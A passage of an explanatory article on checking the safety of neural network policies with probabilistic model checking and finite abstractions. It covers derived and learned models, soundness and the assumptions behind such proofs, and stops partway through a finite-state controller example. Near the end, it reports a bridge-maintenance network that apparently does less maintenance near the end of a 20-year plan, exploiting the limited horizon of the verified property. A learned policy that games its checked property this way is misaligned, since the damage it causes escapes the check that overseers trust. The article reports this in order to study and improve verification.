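# Verifying the Safety of Learned Policies through Extracted Finite-State Models

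## What does it mean to check a neural policy on a finite model?

A neural policy is a neural network that takes what a robot, an aircraft or a program currently observes and returns its next action. Engineers mostly train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and an algorithm adjusts its weights to favor those that earn more reward. The trained policy has thousands or billions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether it will ever drive the robot into a wall.

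Checking a neural policy on a finite model means replacing the network, or the network and its surroundings together, with a small model that has finitely many states, and computing the probability of an accident in that model. This computation is called probabilistic model checking. It dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct, and engineers have since used it on airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft designs, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. The computation is routine on a small finite model. The hard part is determining how far a "safe" result for the model also holds for the network.

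### From a policy to a Markov chain

The standard model of a decision-maker in a random environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a set of available actions in each state, and, for every state s and action a, a probability δ(s,a)(s′) of moving to each next state s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. When the robot tries to move east from one square, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. A policy chooses which action to take. The simplest policies choose a single action π(s) based only on the current state s, while others depend on the whole history.

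Once a policy has fixed every action, only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain (in full a discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC), which consists of states and transition probabilities and nothing else:

P(s,s′) = δ(s,π(s))(s′)

Any question about how the policy behaves over time in that environment is a question about this chain.

Real sensors rarely reveal the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds an observation to each state, and several states may share the same one. A good policy then usually needs memory, because earlier observations help distinguish states that look alike now. This makes verification over all policies much harder, since it involves infinitely many history-dependent policies. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, point out that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every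 case. A single fixed policy with finite memory is easier to verify, because adding the memory to the state gives a Markov chain again. Recurrent networks carry a vector of real numbers from step to step, which has too many possible values to list, so researchers extract from them a finite-state controller, a policy with finitely many memory nodes.

In a toy example, the aisle example, a robot crosses a warehouse under a fixed policy. From the start, it enters a clear aisle with probability 0.9 and a cluttered one with probability 0.1. The clear aisle always leads to the goal. The cluttered aisle leads to a crash with probability 0.5 and otherwise to the goal. This is a Markov chain with five states: start, clear, cluttered, goal and crash.

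### Why single decisions are not enough

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a single call of the network, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give a typical case in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A robot has an obstacle straight ahead, its sensor readings are off by some bounded amount, and the network must not choose "forward" for any reading within that range. Current tools handle such questions fairly well without a model of the environment. But a policy's actions determine what it observes next, so small errors can add up, and a policy that is robust at every step may still reach an unsafe state many steps later.

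ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates the gap. An early prototype compressed a huge lookup table into 45 small networks, which issue one of five advisories every second, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Researchers check, for example, that these networks command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. Their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight. Their search still found near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute. In one of them, the network ordered a turn, which is the sort of behaviour a single-step property demands, but the aircraft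 was already moving away from the intruder's path and the turn took it back in.

### The safety property and its equations

In a random environment hardly any useful policy has a zero chance of an accident, so the safety property is a bound: the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. The usual notation is PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic. With p = 0.1 the property for the warehouse robot is

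P≤0.1 [ F crash ]

where F means "eventually". A step limit can go on the F, so that F≤20 crash covers only the first 20 steps. The operator U, "until", describes order: ¬hazard U goal holds for runs that reach the goal without passing through a hazard first. And P=? in place of the bound makes the tool return the probability itself.

The two best-known tools are PRISM and Storm. Both accept models in the PRISM language, in which the aisle example takes a few lines:

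```
dtmc
module robot
  s : [0..4] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 clear, 2 cluttered, 3 goal, 4 crash
  [] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> 1:(s'=3);
  [] s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=4) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [] s>=3 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "crash" = s=4;
```

Each command has a condition on the current state before the arrow, and the possible next states with their probabilities after it.

To find the crash probability, the model checker sets up one unknown per state. Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching a crash from state s. Then x(s) = 1 if s is itself a crash state, and x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a crash, which a search through the graph can establish. For every other state,

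x(s) = Σ P(s,s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

This is a system of linear equations with a unique solution, and its size grows only linearly with the number of states, as *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020) notes. For the robot it reads:

```
x(crash)     = 1
x(goal)      = 0
x(clear)     = 0
x(cluttered) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0    = 0.5
x(start)     = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.5  = 0.05
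```

The crash probability is 0.05, so the robot satisfies the bound of 0.1 but would violate a bound of 0.01. The equations here can be solved one at a time, starting from the final states, because the robot never returns to a state it has left. For the grid robot that stays put with probability 0.4, the same unknown appears on both sides of the equation. In larger models, groups of states depend on one another, so the tool has to solve their equations together.

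Sometimes the model leaves a choice open. Suppose that nobody had fixed what the robot does in the cluttered aisle, and that besides driving on it could wait for someone to clear the way, after which it always reaches the goal. The model is now an MDP, and it satisfies the PCTL bound only if the bound holds under every policy. It is enough to check the worst one. The equation for a state with a choice becomes

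x(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s,a)(s′) · x(s′)

and for the cluttered aisle this gives max(0.5, 0) = 0.5, hence 0.05 at the start once more. Taking the minimum instead gives 0. The usual name for whoever makes these worst-case choices is the adversary. For reachability the adversary needs neither memory nor dice: one fixed choice per state attains the maximum from all states at once, a classic result that *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) restates. The same paper notes that checking much richer temporal formulas also comes down to reachability, which is why so much of the field's effort goes into this one problem.

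The tools that solve these equations can return probabilities that are too low. Linear programming gives exact answers, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. By default, PRISM and Storm use variants of value iteration, which starts with 0 for every state outside the target and applies the equations repeatedly, so the values rise towards the solution. Until about 2014, the popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop, and could halt far from the true result. Underestimating a crash probability is dangerous because it makes the policy look safer than it is. The remedy is to compute a second sequence that descends towards the solution from above, and to stop when the two are close. Volk and colleagues give an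 example from a children's board game in which the best achievable chance of winning is 0.6314. When the user relaxes the required precision to 0.1, Storm returns 0.5815, which is too low but within the tolerance.

### Asking the network about every state

If the environment is a finite MDP of moderate size, a neural policy needs no simplification. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built a tool for this case, *COOL-MC*, on top of Storm. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to get an action, adds every state that can follow with its probability, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is exactly the Markov chain that the policy induces, restricted to the states it can reach. One could instead ignore the network and check the whole MDP, but *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) points out that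 this yields only bounds on what any policy could do and runs out of memory sooner.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does both for a model of sepsis treatment in intensive care. The MDP has 717 states and 25 actions, each a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses. Over all possible policies, the survival probability ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. The chain for one trained network has 35,045 transitions, compared with the MDP's 112,821, and achieves the maximum survival probability of 0.8751.

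This number involves no approximation of the network, but the model of the environment is approximate. Its transition probabilities are estimated from roughly 17,000 patient records, its states are clusters of similar patients, and the records reflect medical practice between 2001 and 2012. Gross also found that the network relies mostly on how much fluid the patient received in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's condition. A policy like that can perform badly in a hospital even if it is optimal in the model.

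### When there are too many states

Listing every state quickly becomes impractical. A robot with ten sensor readings, each rounded to a hundred levels, has 10²⁰ possible inputs. A group of N drones with |S| states each has |S|ᴺ states in total. Brázdil and colleagues put the practical limit of value iteration at a few million states, after which the tools run out of time or memory. Larger models have been analyzed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in their 2025 history, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states. But that analysis relied on compact data structures that exploit regularity in the model, and a trained network's decisions seldom have much regularity. If positions and speeds are continuous, there are infinitely many states, so listing them all is impossible.

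An alternative is to simulate the policy many times and count crashes. This method, called statistical model checking, needs no small model and works for networks of any size. It provides a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that the estimate lies within a given error with a given confidence. This would be enough for the warehouse robot, but rare accidents require many more runs. Claiming with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below one in a million takes about three million crash-free runs. Bak and Tran also tried simulation on ACAS Xu. In 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, they found about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical gap between the aircraft was closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained no collisions even though collisions were possible. Basic simulation also requires a model with no open choices,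 because sampling random outcomes doesn't show which choices lead to the worst case.

### Abstraction, and two ways to be wrong

The other option is abstraction, which uses a smaller model where one abstract state stands for many concrete ones. In the warehouse, one might merge the two aisles into a single state called "aisle". But it is then unclear how to define that state's transitions, because the robot never crashes from one of the merged states and crashes half the time from the other.

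A cautious modeller keeps both possibilities and lets the adversary choose between them. The crash probability of the abstract model then lies anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the true value of 0.05 is inside that range. This is no accident of the numbers. If every step of the concrete system has a counterpart in the abstract one, the worst case of the abstract model can only be worse:

Pr(F crash) in the concrete system ≤ Prᵐᵃˣ(F crash) in the abstract model

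If the right-hand side is at most p, so is the left-hand side. A method with this property is sound, meaning that if it finds the finite model safe, the concrete system is also safe under stated assumptions. These usually include that the environment model is correct. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) names two formal relations that establish this correspondence, simulation and bisimulation. A simulation relation guarantees that the abstract model can match every concrete step. Under a bisimulation, the concrete system can also match every abstract step, so the abstraction neither loses nor adds behavior. Storm can use bisimulation to shrink the board game of Volk and colleagues by 95% without changing any result, but a reduction that large requires a model with a lot of redundancy.

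A cautious abstraction can raise false alarms. With a bound of 0.1, the merged warehouse model fails the check at 0.5, although the robot itself passes at 0.05. The gap can be large. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) gives an example of a small program for which a first abstraction puts the maximal probability of reaching the target between 0.01 and 1, and a slightly finer one narrows this to exactly 0.01. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) can automate this step by using each spurious violation to decide which abstract states to split.

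False assurance is the opposite error, a verdict of "safe" for a system that exceeds the bound. Suppose that another modeller, instead of reasoning about the merged aisle, watches the robot cross the warehouse 20 times and counts the crashes. The probability of seeing no crash is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the model has a crash probability of 0 and passes even the bound of 0.01 that the real robot violates. False assurance is more serious than a false alarm, which only wastes engineers' time, because it can lead to the loss of a robot or worse.

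Even a small change, such as rounding a network's inputs, can lose soundness. Bak and Tran's method rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid before the network receives it, so the network has finitely many possible inputs. For fast aircraft, between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system free of collisions after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They add that this does not prove the unrounded system safe. The network might act differently between two grid points. If the aircraft also used the rounding, the proof would cover the controller that flies.

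### Derived and learned models

The two modellers in the warehouse represent the two families of methods in this field, derived and learned abstractions. A derived abstraction is computed from the network and the environment model, with a separate proof that it leaves out no behaviour. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which replaces a network with a smaller one, stresses that a proof about the smaller network guarantees nothing about the original without a second proof that the smaller network over-approximates it. A learned abstraction is fitted to sampled behaviour. It can be far smaller and, on average, far more accurate than a derived one, but its construction does not rule out false assurance.

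The families overlap somewhat. Some learned models come with a statistical guarantee. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), for example, the abstraction of a system with unknown dynamics is sound with a stated confidence. A derived method, in turn, may use an interval MDP, which represents uncertain probabilities as intervals whose end points have to be estimated from data. The question to ask of any verdict is still whether someone proved that the finite model covers the real behaviour or only measured how closely it resembles it.

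It also matters which part of the system the finite model replaces. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) replace the policy. They trained decision trees to imitate the networks that steer a group of five to seven drones, translated the trees into PRISM, and obtained a collision probability of 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The trees choose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. This agreement, called fidelity, is high, but it still allows about four different decisions per drone over a 200-step flight, so Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their model errs on the safe side. As a check, they simulated the original networks and found safety probabilities within 0.6 percentage points of the model's.

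In the sepsis study, the environment is learned and the network enters the chain unchanged. Other methods abstract the policy and the environment together. Mazouni and colleagues describe one by Vinzent and co-workers that groups states by which of a few yes-or-no conditions they satisfy (predicate abstraction), then works out which groups the policy can reach. That method derives its model, whereas someone who has only logs of a robot's runs has to learn a model of the policy and environment together.

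Methods that combine proof and learning need the most care, because a valid proof can be about the wrong object. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, study controllers that act on camera images. No formula describes a camera, so they train a second network to generate the image for each state, with a few adjustable inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. They then apply sound methods to the controller, the image generator and the vehicle's motion together. On an emergency-braking task with colour images, they settle over 80% of the state space, proving each region safe or finding a failure in it. These proofs hold for the generated images, and they extend to the real camera only as far as the generator is accurate. The evidence for its accuracy is a comparison with held-out frames.

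## How can a finite model be derived from a network so that no behaviour is missed?

In a finite environment, the simplest way to capture everything a network can do is to run it in every state it can reach. COOL-MC does this for policies that always take the same action in the same state. Many trained networks instead output a probability for each action and draw one at random. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the construction to these stochastic policies. They weight each transition of the environment by the probability π(a|s) that the network picks action a in state s:

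P(s,s′) = Σ π(a|s) · δ(s,a)(s′), summed over all actions a

In their example, the action UP leads from square A to square B with probability 0.2, and the network picks UP in A with probability 0.3. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.06. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
build(s):
    if s already has its transitions, stop
    run the network on s to get π(·|s)
    for every action a with π(a|s) > 0
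    and every state s′ with δ(s,a)(s′) > 0:
        add π(a|s) · δ(s,a)(s′) to P(s,s′)
    call build on each of these s′
```

The procedure continues from every possible successor, so it visits every state that some run could reach. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any number of layers and neurons. Storm then computes the crash probability on the complete chain. The result is exact except for a numerical error that *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes as small.

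A model that follows only the most probable action in each state can miss unsafe behaviour. COOL-MC originally handled stochastic policies this way. Gross and Spieker compared this method with one that includes every action the policy might take, using a version of the video game Crazy Climber in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. Following only the most probable actions produced a chain of 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0. The full chain had 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1, because over an unlimited number of steps even a rare wrong move eventually causes a collision.

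### Where the exact chain stops scaling

The full Crazy Climber chain took 1,313 seconds. In another game, where an agent avoids two moving obstacles, 15,625 states took about as long because they had 892,165 transitions between them. Almost all of this time went to building the chain state by state and querying the network at each one, rather than to model checking. Without the network, Storm built and checked the entire MDP in 0.4 seconds for the first game and 2 seconds for the second.

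Policies that don't randomise are easier to model exactly, since they tend to visit a small part of the environment. In a 2026 study of a blood bank's platelet orders, Gross obtained a chain of 5,209 states from an MDP of 1,684,220. Under the network's policy, the blood bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps with probability 2.9%. Under the best possible policy, the probability is about 3 in 10 billion, so the exact method also showed how far training fell short of the safest policy. For a network that schedules repairs on three bridges, Gross built a model of 27,856 states in 51 seconds.

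Large environments still have too many states to list. The method also requires a memoryless policy with discrete states and actions, so it can't be used on a pendulum, whose angle is a real number.

### Merging states without losing any

A model of such a system has to group states, and the grouping must keep everything that any member of a group can do. In the merged warehouse model, the abstract state "aisle" therefore has two choices, one for each of the original aisles:

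```
aisle, choice 1:  goal with probability 1
aisle, choice 2:  crash with probability 0.5, goal with probability 0.5
```

The robot now enters "aisle" with probability 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the adversary's choice there produces the whole interval [0, 0.5].

Averaging the two choices with weights 0.9 and 0.1 would give the true crash probability, 0.05, for this starting point, but the weights can differ for others. From another starting point, the robot might enter the cluttered aisle half the time. The real crash probability would then be 0.25, while the averaged model would still give 0.05. The interval covers both cases and any other mix of the two aisles, but the model no longer records how rarely the robot enters the cluttered aisle from the original starting point.

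This works in general if the abstract model meets three conditions. An abstract state counts as unsafe if even one of its members is unsafe. Every member has a choice that reproduces its action, with the same probabilities. And the abstract state that follows contains the successor of every member that the choice covers. Then for every number of steps k, and every concrete state s in an abstract state ŝ,

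Pr(F≤k crash) from s ≤ Prᵐᵃˣ(F≤k crash) from ŝ

The proof is by induction on the number of steps k. For k = 0, the inequality follows from the rule for unsafe states. Suppose it holds for k − 1 steps. If s moves to s′ with some probability, the choice that covers s moves with the same probability to an abstract state containing s′. By the induction hypothesis, the worst-case crash probability from that abstract state is at least the real crash probability from s′. This choice is therefore at least as dangerous as s, and the adversary takes the most dangerous choice available, so the inequality holds for k steps. One can trust a "safe" verdict because every error in the construction raises the computed probability.

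### Regions where the network's action is constant

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) turns this into an algorithm, MOSAIC, for networks that control continuous systems. Each abstract state is a box with an interval for each variable, such as an angle between 0.1 and 0.2 and a speed between 0 and 0.05. The networks always take the same action in the same state. The randomness comes from a faulty actuator, which carries out an action twice with probability 0.2.

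To build the choices for a box, MOSAIC must determine which actions the network takes in it. The box contains infinitely many points, so MOSAIC uses branch and bound. For each action a, it appends a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network picks a. It then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the box. If the upper bound is below zero, the network picks a everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above zero, the network never picks a there. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half.

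Take a toy network with two neurons and one input x, a position between 0 and 1. It slows the robot down wherever

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.3

is negative, which is the case between 0.3 and 0.7. (ReLU, the most common neuron function, replaces negative numbers with 0.) Bounding each term separately gives, for the left half:

```
x in             bounds on g         result
[0, 1]           [-0.7, 1.3]         undecided, split
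[0, 0.5]         [-0.2, 0.3]         undecided, split
[0, 0.25]        [0.05, 0.3]         never slows down
[0.25, 0.5]      [-0.2, 0.05]        undecided, split
[0.25, 0.375]    [-0.075, 0.05]      undecided, split
[0.375, 0.5]     [-0.2, -0.075]      always slows down
```

The policy switches actions at 0.3, which repeated halving never hits exactly, so a small undecided interval always remains. Once that interval reaches the minimum size, a sound model must keep both actions for it.

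The bounds on the right half are too loose. Between 0.75 and 1 the network never slows down, and the true values of g run from 0.05 to 0.3. But the computed bounds are [−0.2, 0.55], because the calculation combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, and these never occur at the same x. MOSAIC gets tighter bounds by using linear constraints on each neuron. Loose bounds never produce a wrong answer, but they require more splitting, and the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case because the underlying problem is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues point out.

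Running the network once at the centre of each box would be much faster, but it can miss behaviour. In the toy example, the network slows down at 0.375, the centre of [0.25, 0.5], so the model would miss that it drives on at 0.26. Sun and Shoukry (2021) use this method in *NNSynth* to design controllers for systems with uncertain dynamics. The missed behaviour doesn't affect their guarantee because they don't deploy the network. They use it to suggest actions, then compute a new controller that applies one action throughout each box, and the guarantee is for that controller.

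Once MOSAIC has divided a box into parts where the network's action is constant, each part becomes one choice in an MDP. Suppose the network pushes the pendulum left throughout one part. The choice for that part leads with probability 0.8 to a box containing every state that one left push can produce, and with probability 0.2 to a box containing every state that two can produce. The adversary in this MDP chooses where in the box the pendulum is, not which action the network takes.

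After solving the MDP, MOSAIC can split the starting boxes whose failure bound is too high and rebuild the model from the smaller boxes. Bacci and Parker tested it on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, both with networks of three layers of 64 neurons. The pendulum's first model had about 160,000 states, which grew to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart's model had about 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes. The failure bound was 0 for part of the pendulum's starting region, so that part is safe at any threshold.

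These results cover seven time steps, whereas training episodes ran for up to 1,000. The difficulty is covering infinitely many starting states at once. A single starting state would give at most 2⁷ = 128 runs, since each step has two possible outcomes. The set of states that can follow a box is usually tilted or curved. The next box has to enclose this whole set, so its corners include states the system can't reach. Later boxes have to enclose the successors of those states too, so the excess grows with each step until some box touches the unsafe region.

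### Networks that choose at random

A stochastic policy breaks this scheme. The network may push left with probability 0.61 at one point and 0.62 at the next, so no region has constant behaviour, however small it is. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build an interval MDP, in which each transition carries a range of probabilities. The adversary now settles two things at every step: which part of the region the system is in, and the exact probabilities, which have to lie within their ranges and add up to 1. The worst case after k steps is

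xₖ(s) = max over choices j, max over allowed probabilities p, of Σ p(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)

The inner maximum is easy to find. Every successor first gets its lowest allowed probability, and the remaining probability is then assigned up to each successor's upper limit, starting with the most dangerous. Suppose the warehouse robot enters the cluttered aisle with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on its exact starting position, and otherwise enters the clear one. The adversary picks 0.2, so the crash probability is at most 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. Standard tools now support interval MDPs, and Volk and colleagues demonstrate this support in Storm.

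The ranges must be computed from the network, with proof that they cover every state in the region. Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the exact maximum of a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron can be written in this form by adding one variable that is 0 or 1. The neuron passes its input on when the variable is 0 and outputs 0 when the variable is 1. The solver then finds the highest and lowest scores that the network gives each action anywhere in the region, solving two optimisation problems per action.

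The softmax function, which is not linear, converts scores to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each action's score by the sum of the exponentials for all actions. An action is most probable when its own score is at its highest and all the others are at their lowest. Bacci and Parker compute the upper bound from this combination, even if no state in the region produces it. For example, if two actions have scores that both range from 0 to 1, each gets a probability range from 0.27 to 0.73, even if the two scores are equal in every state and the real probability is therefore always 0.5.

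Smaller regions give narrower ranges, so the method splits a region until the widest range falls below a threshold. To decide where to cut, it runs the network on 1,000 random points in the region and looks for the line that best separates high from low probabilities, measured by cross-entropy. Sampling does not endanger the proof because it only guides the cuts, and the solver computes every range in the final model.

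Bacci and Parker tried this on three systems. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and must not run into it. The third is again a pendulum. They varied the shape of the regions, the threshold for splitting, and whether the method reuses an earlier region when a new one lies inside it, which saves time but makes the model coarser. A selection of their results:

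| System | Steps | Shape | Threshold | Reuses regions | Failure probability at most | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting states | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
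| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The ball shows most clearly how much the choice of shape can affect the bound. With many starting states, rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. Using octagons, the method proved that the same network never lets the ball stop within 20 steps, so the 0.63 was entirely due to the rectangles. For the car, the table doesn't show whether the true failure probability is close to 0.031 or exactly 0. The method also computes a second, lower number, but Bacci and Parker warn that it isn't necessarily a lower bound on the real probability.

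The horizons are typically the longest the method could handle within three hours, for networks with two layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Building the model took most of that time, and solving it was quick.

### Grouping states by true and false conditions

Boxes and octagons suit physical quantities, but logical conditions often group states better in planning problems with whole-number variables, such as stacking blocks. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, call their method policy predicate abstraction. It starts from a list of linear constraints, called predicates, such as "x ≥ y" or "x = 7". An abstract state records which predicates are true and which are false, and stands for all concrete states that match. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, however many concrete states there are.

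The model has a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B if at least one concrete state in A leads to one in B when the network acts. To find out, the method asks an SMT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints. In an example from the paper, x and y lie between 0 and 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action lowers x by 1. Can this action make the predicate false? The solver looks for values with

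x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y

and finds x = y = 1. So the transition exists if nothing restricts the action.

For policy verification, the solver must also check that the network would select this action. Vinzent and colleagues add one constraint for each neuron and require the action's score to be higher than all others. Suppose the network lowers x only if x is at least y + 1. Then x′ is still at least y, so the constraints contradict one another and the transition is left out of the model.

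If the real system can go from a starting state to an unsafe one, each step of that run appears in the model as an abstract transition. So if the model has no path from a starting state to an unsafe one, the network is safe. A path to an unsafe abstract state does not prove that the network is unsafe, because the path can be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it. For example, the model can contain a path through abstract states A, B and C even though the concrete states in B that can be reached from A are different from those that lead to C.

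Each solver query covers one decision, so it contains one copy of the network. An ordinary search through the abstract states then links the steps and covers runs of any length. The main alternative, bounded model checking, encodes an entire run in a single query and needs a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues gave it 12 hours per problem. It got no further than six steps on their block-stacking tasks, and it could not finish even one step for the largest networks on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game. Listing all reachable states one by one exhausted the 4 gigabytes of memory on everything except a small racing game.

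Answering a question about even one decision takes a lot of computation. The general-purpose solver Z3 was impractical on its own, but the method became practical with Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, which treats the whole-number variables as real numbers. If Marabou finds no solution among the real numbers, there is none among the whole numbers either. If it returns a fractional value such as x = 2.5, the method runs Marabou again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3, and continues this way until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

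The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. For stacks of six and eight blocks, the method proved that no run puts too many blocks on the table. The predicates had to capture everything about the blocks' positions but could leave out the cost of moving them. On the 8-puzzle, the method proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe. Some of the other 61 may be unsafe, since bounded model checking found a two-step path to an unsafe position for one of the puzzle networks. In the racing game, the method proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, and the model was then no longer an abstraction.

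Surprisingly, with many predicates, checking the task with the network was often faster than checking it without it. Each solver query is harder, but the network visits so few states that far fewer queries are needed.

Mazouni and colleagues criticise the method for needing full access to the network, a formal model of the task, and predicates supplied by hand, though later versions find the predicates automatically. A bigger restriction for probabilistic safety is that the model has no probabilities. Verification can show that an accident is impossible, but not that its probability is at most one in ten. For this reason, Vinzent and colleagues had to leave the slippery road, on which an action can fail, out of the racing game. If every action fails, the car always ends up in a wall, and this possibility makes every policy count as unsafe, however unlikely it is.

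### What the proofs assume

All of these guarantees depend on the environment model. Bacci and Parker assume that they know the equations of motion. In the 2020 experiments, they also assume that the actuator repeats an action with probability exactly 0.2 at each step, independently of earlier faults. In the bridge study, Gross made up some of the transition probabilities and advises caution about the resulting failure rate of 3.55%. If the warehouse robot actually meets a cluttered aisle three times in ten, its crash probability is 0.15, even if the proof of 0.05 is correct for the model.

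Small simplifications can also make a model miss behaviour. The platelet model caps daily demand at 20 units, which removes the largest spikes in demand. According to Gross, about half of all stockouts come from a single sudden spike when stock was not already low. The effect of the cap is probably small here. If demand follows the Poisson distribution that Gross assumes, it would exceed 20 on only about 1 in 10,000 of the busiest weekdays, when it averages 8. The effect would be larger if demand had a heavier tail.

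The proofs also assume that the unsafe label covers everything one wants to avoid. In the racing game, Vinzent and colleagues check for a collision only at the end point of each move, so a car that passes straight through a wall and stops on the other side counts as safe. In their planning tasks, a network may also pick an action that is impossible in the current state, which ends the run, so a robot that is stuck forever also counts as safe.

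The bridge study gives a subtler example, because its model covers 20 years and a collapse in year 21 doesn't count as a failure. To test whether the network exploits this, Gross fed it a false date that always showed one of the last four years of the plan. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. The network evidently does less maintenance near the end of the plan, and the property that the model checker verifies doesn't cover part of the resulting damage.

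The last assumption is that the network computes with exact arithmetic. Vinzent and colleagues treat weights as exact fractions and neuron values as real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which round the result of every operation, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This hardly matters when one action's score is clearly the highest, but when two scores nearly tie, the deployed network might take an action that the proof has ruled out. An exact tie is a problem even without rounding, because the constraints require the chosen action to score strictly higher than all others. The model therefore has no action for a tied state, whereas the software would pick one.

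COOL-MC avoids most of this because it runs the network itself and records what it does, rounding included, but the robot then has to use the same software and hardware. The other methods could treat every action as possible if its score is within a small margin of the highest. The margin has to be at least as large as the worst rounding error. This would make the model a little coarser, but it would then cover the network that actually runs.

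## How is a finite controller extracted from a network, and whose safety is then checked?

The derived models described so far need a policy whose action depends only on the current state. A recurrent network's action also depends on its hidden state h, a vector of real numbers. At each step the network computes a new h from the old one and the latest observation, and picks its action from h. COOL-MC's method of listing all reachable states fails here because two different histories almost never lead to exactly the same h, so the list would keep growing with every step.

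Checking the network directly with a solver is no easier. As Carr, Jansen and Topcu explain in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), this requires fixing the length of the run and unrolling the network into one layer per step. The available solvers also rely on ReLU neurons, so they cannot handle LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network that uses gates to control what stays in memory.

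Extracting a finite-state controller avoids both problems, and a few memory nodes may be enough. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) hypothesize that in many cases the continuous memory only keeps track of one or more discrete concepts. For example, a robot that has to know whether it passed a red lamp needs one bit of memory, even if its network spreads that bit over 32 real numbers.

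### The controller and its product with the environment

A finite-state controller (FSC) has a finite set N of memory nodes, a starting node n₀ and two probability tables, α and η. When the controller is in node n and observes z, it takes action a with probability α(a|n,z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′|n,z).

Suppose that in the aisle example a lamp at the entrance shows red before the cluttered aisle and green before the clear one, and that the two aisles look identical from inside. As before, the robot can drive on or wait for someone to clear the way. Two nodes are enough:

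```
node 0, red lamp:       go on, move to node 1
node 0, inside aisle:   drive, stay in node 0
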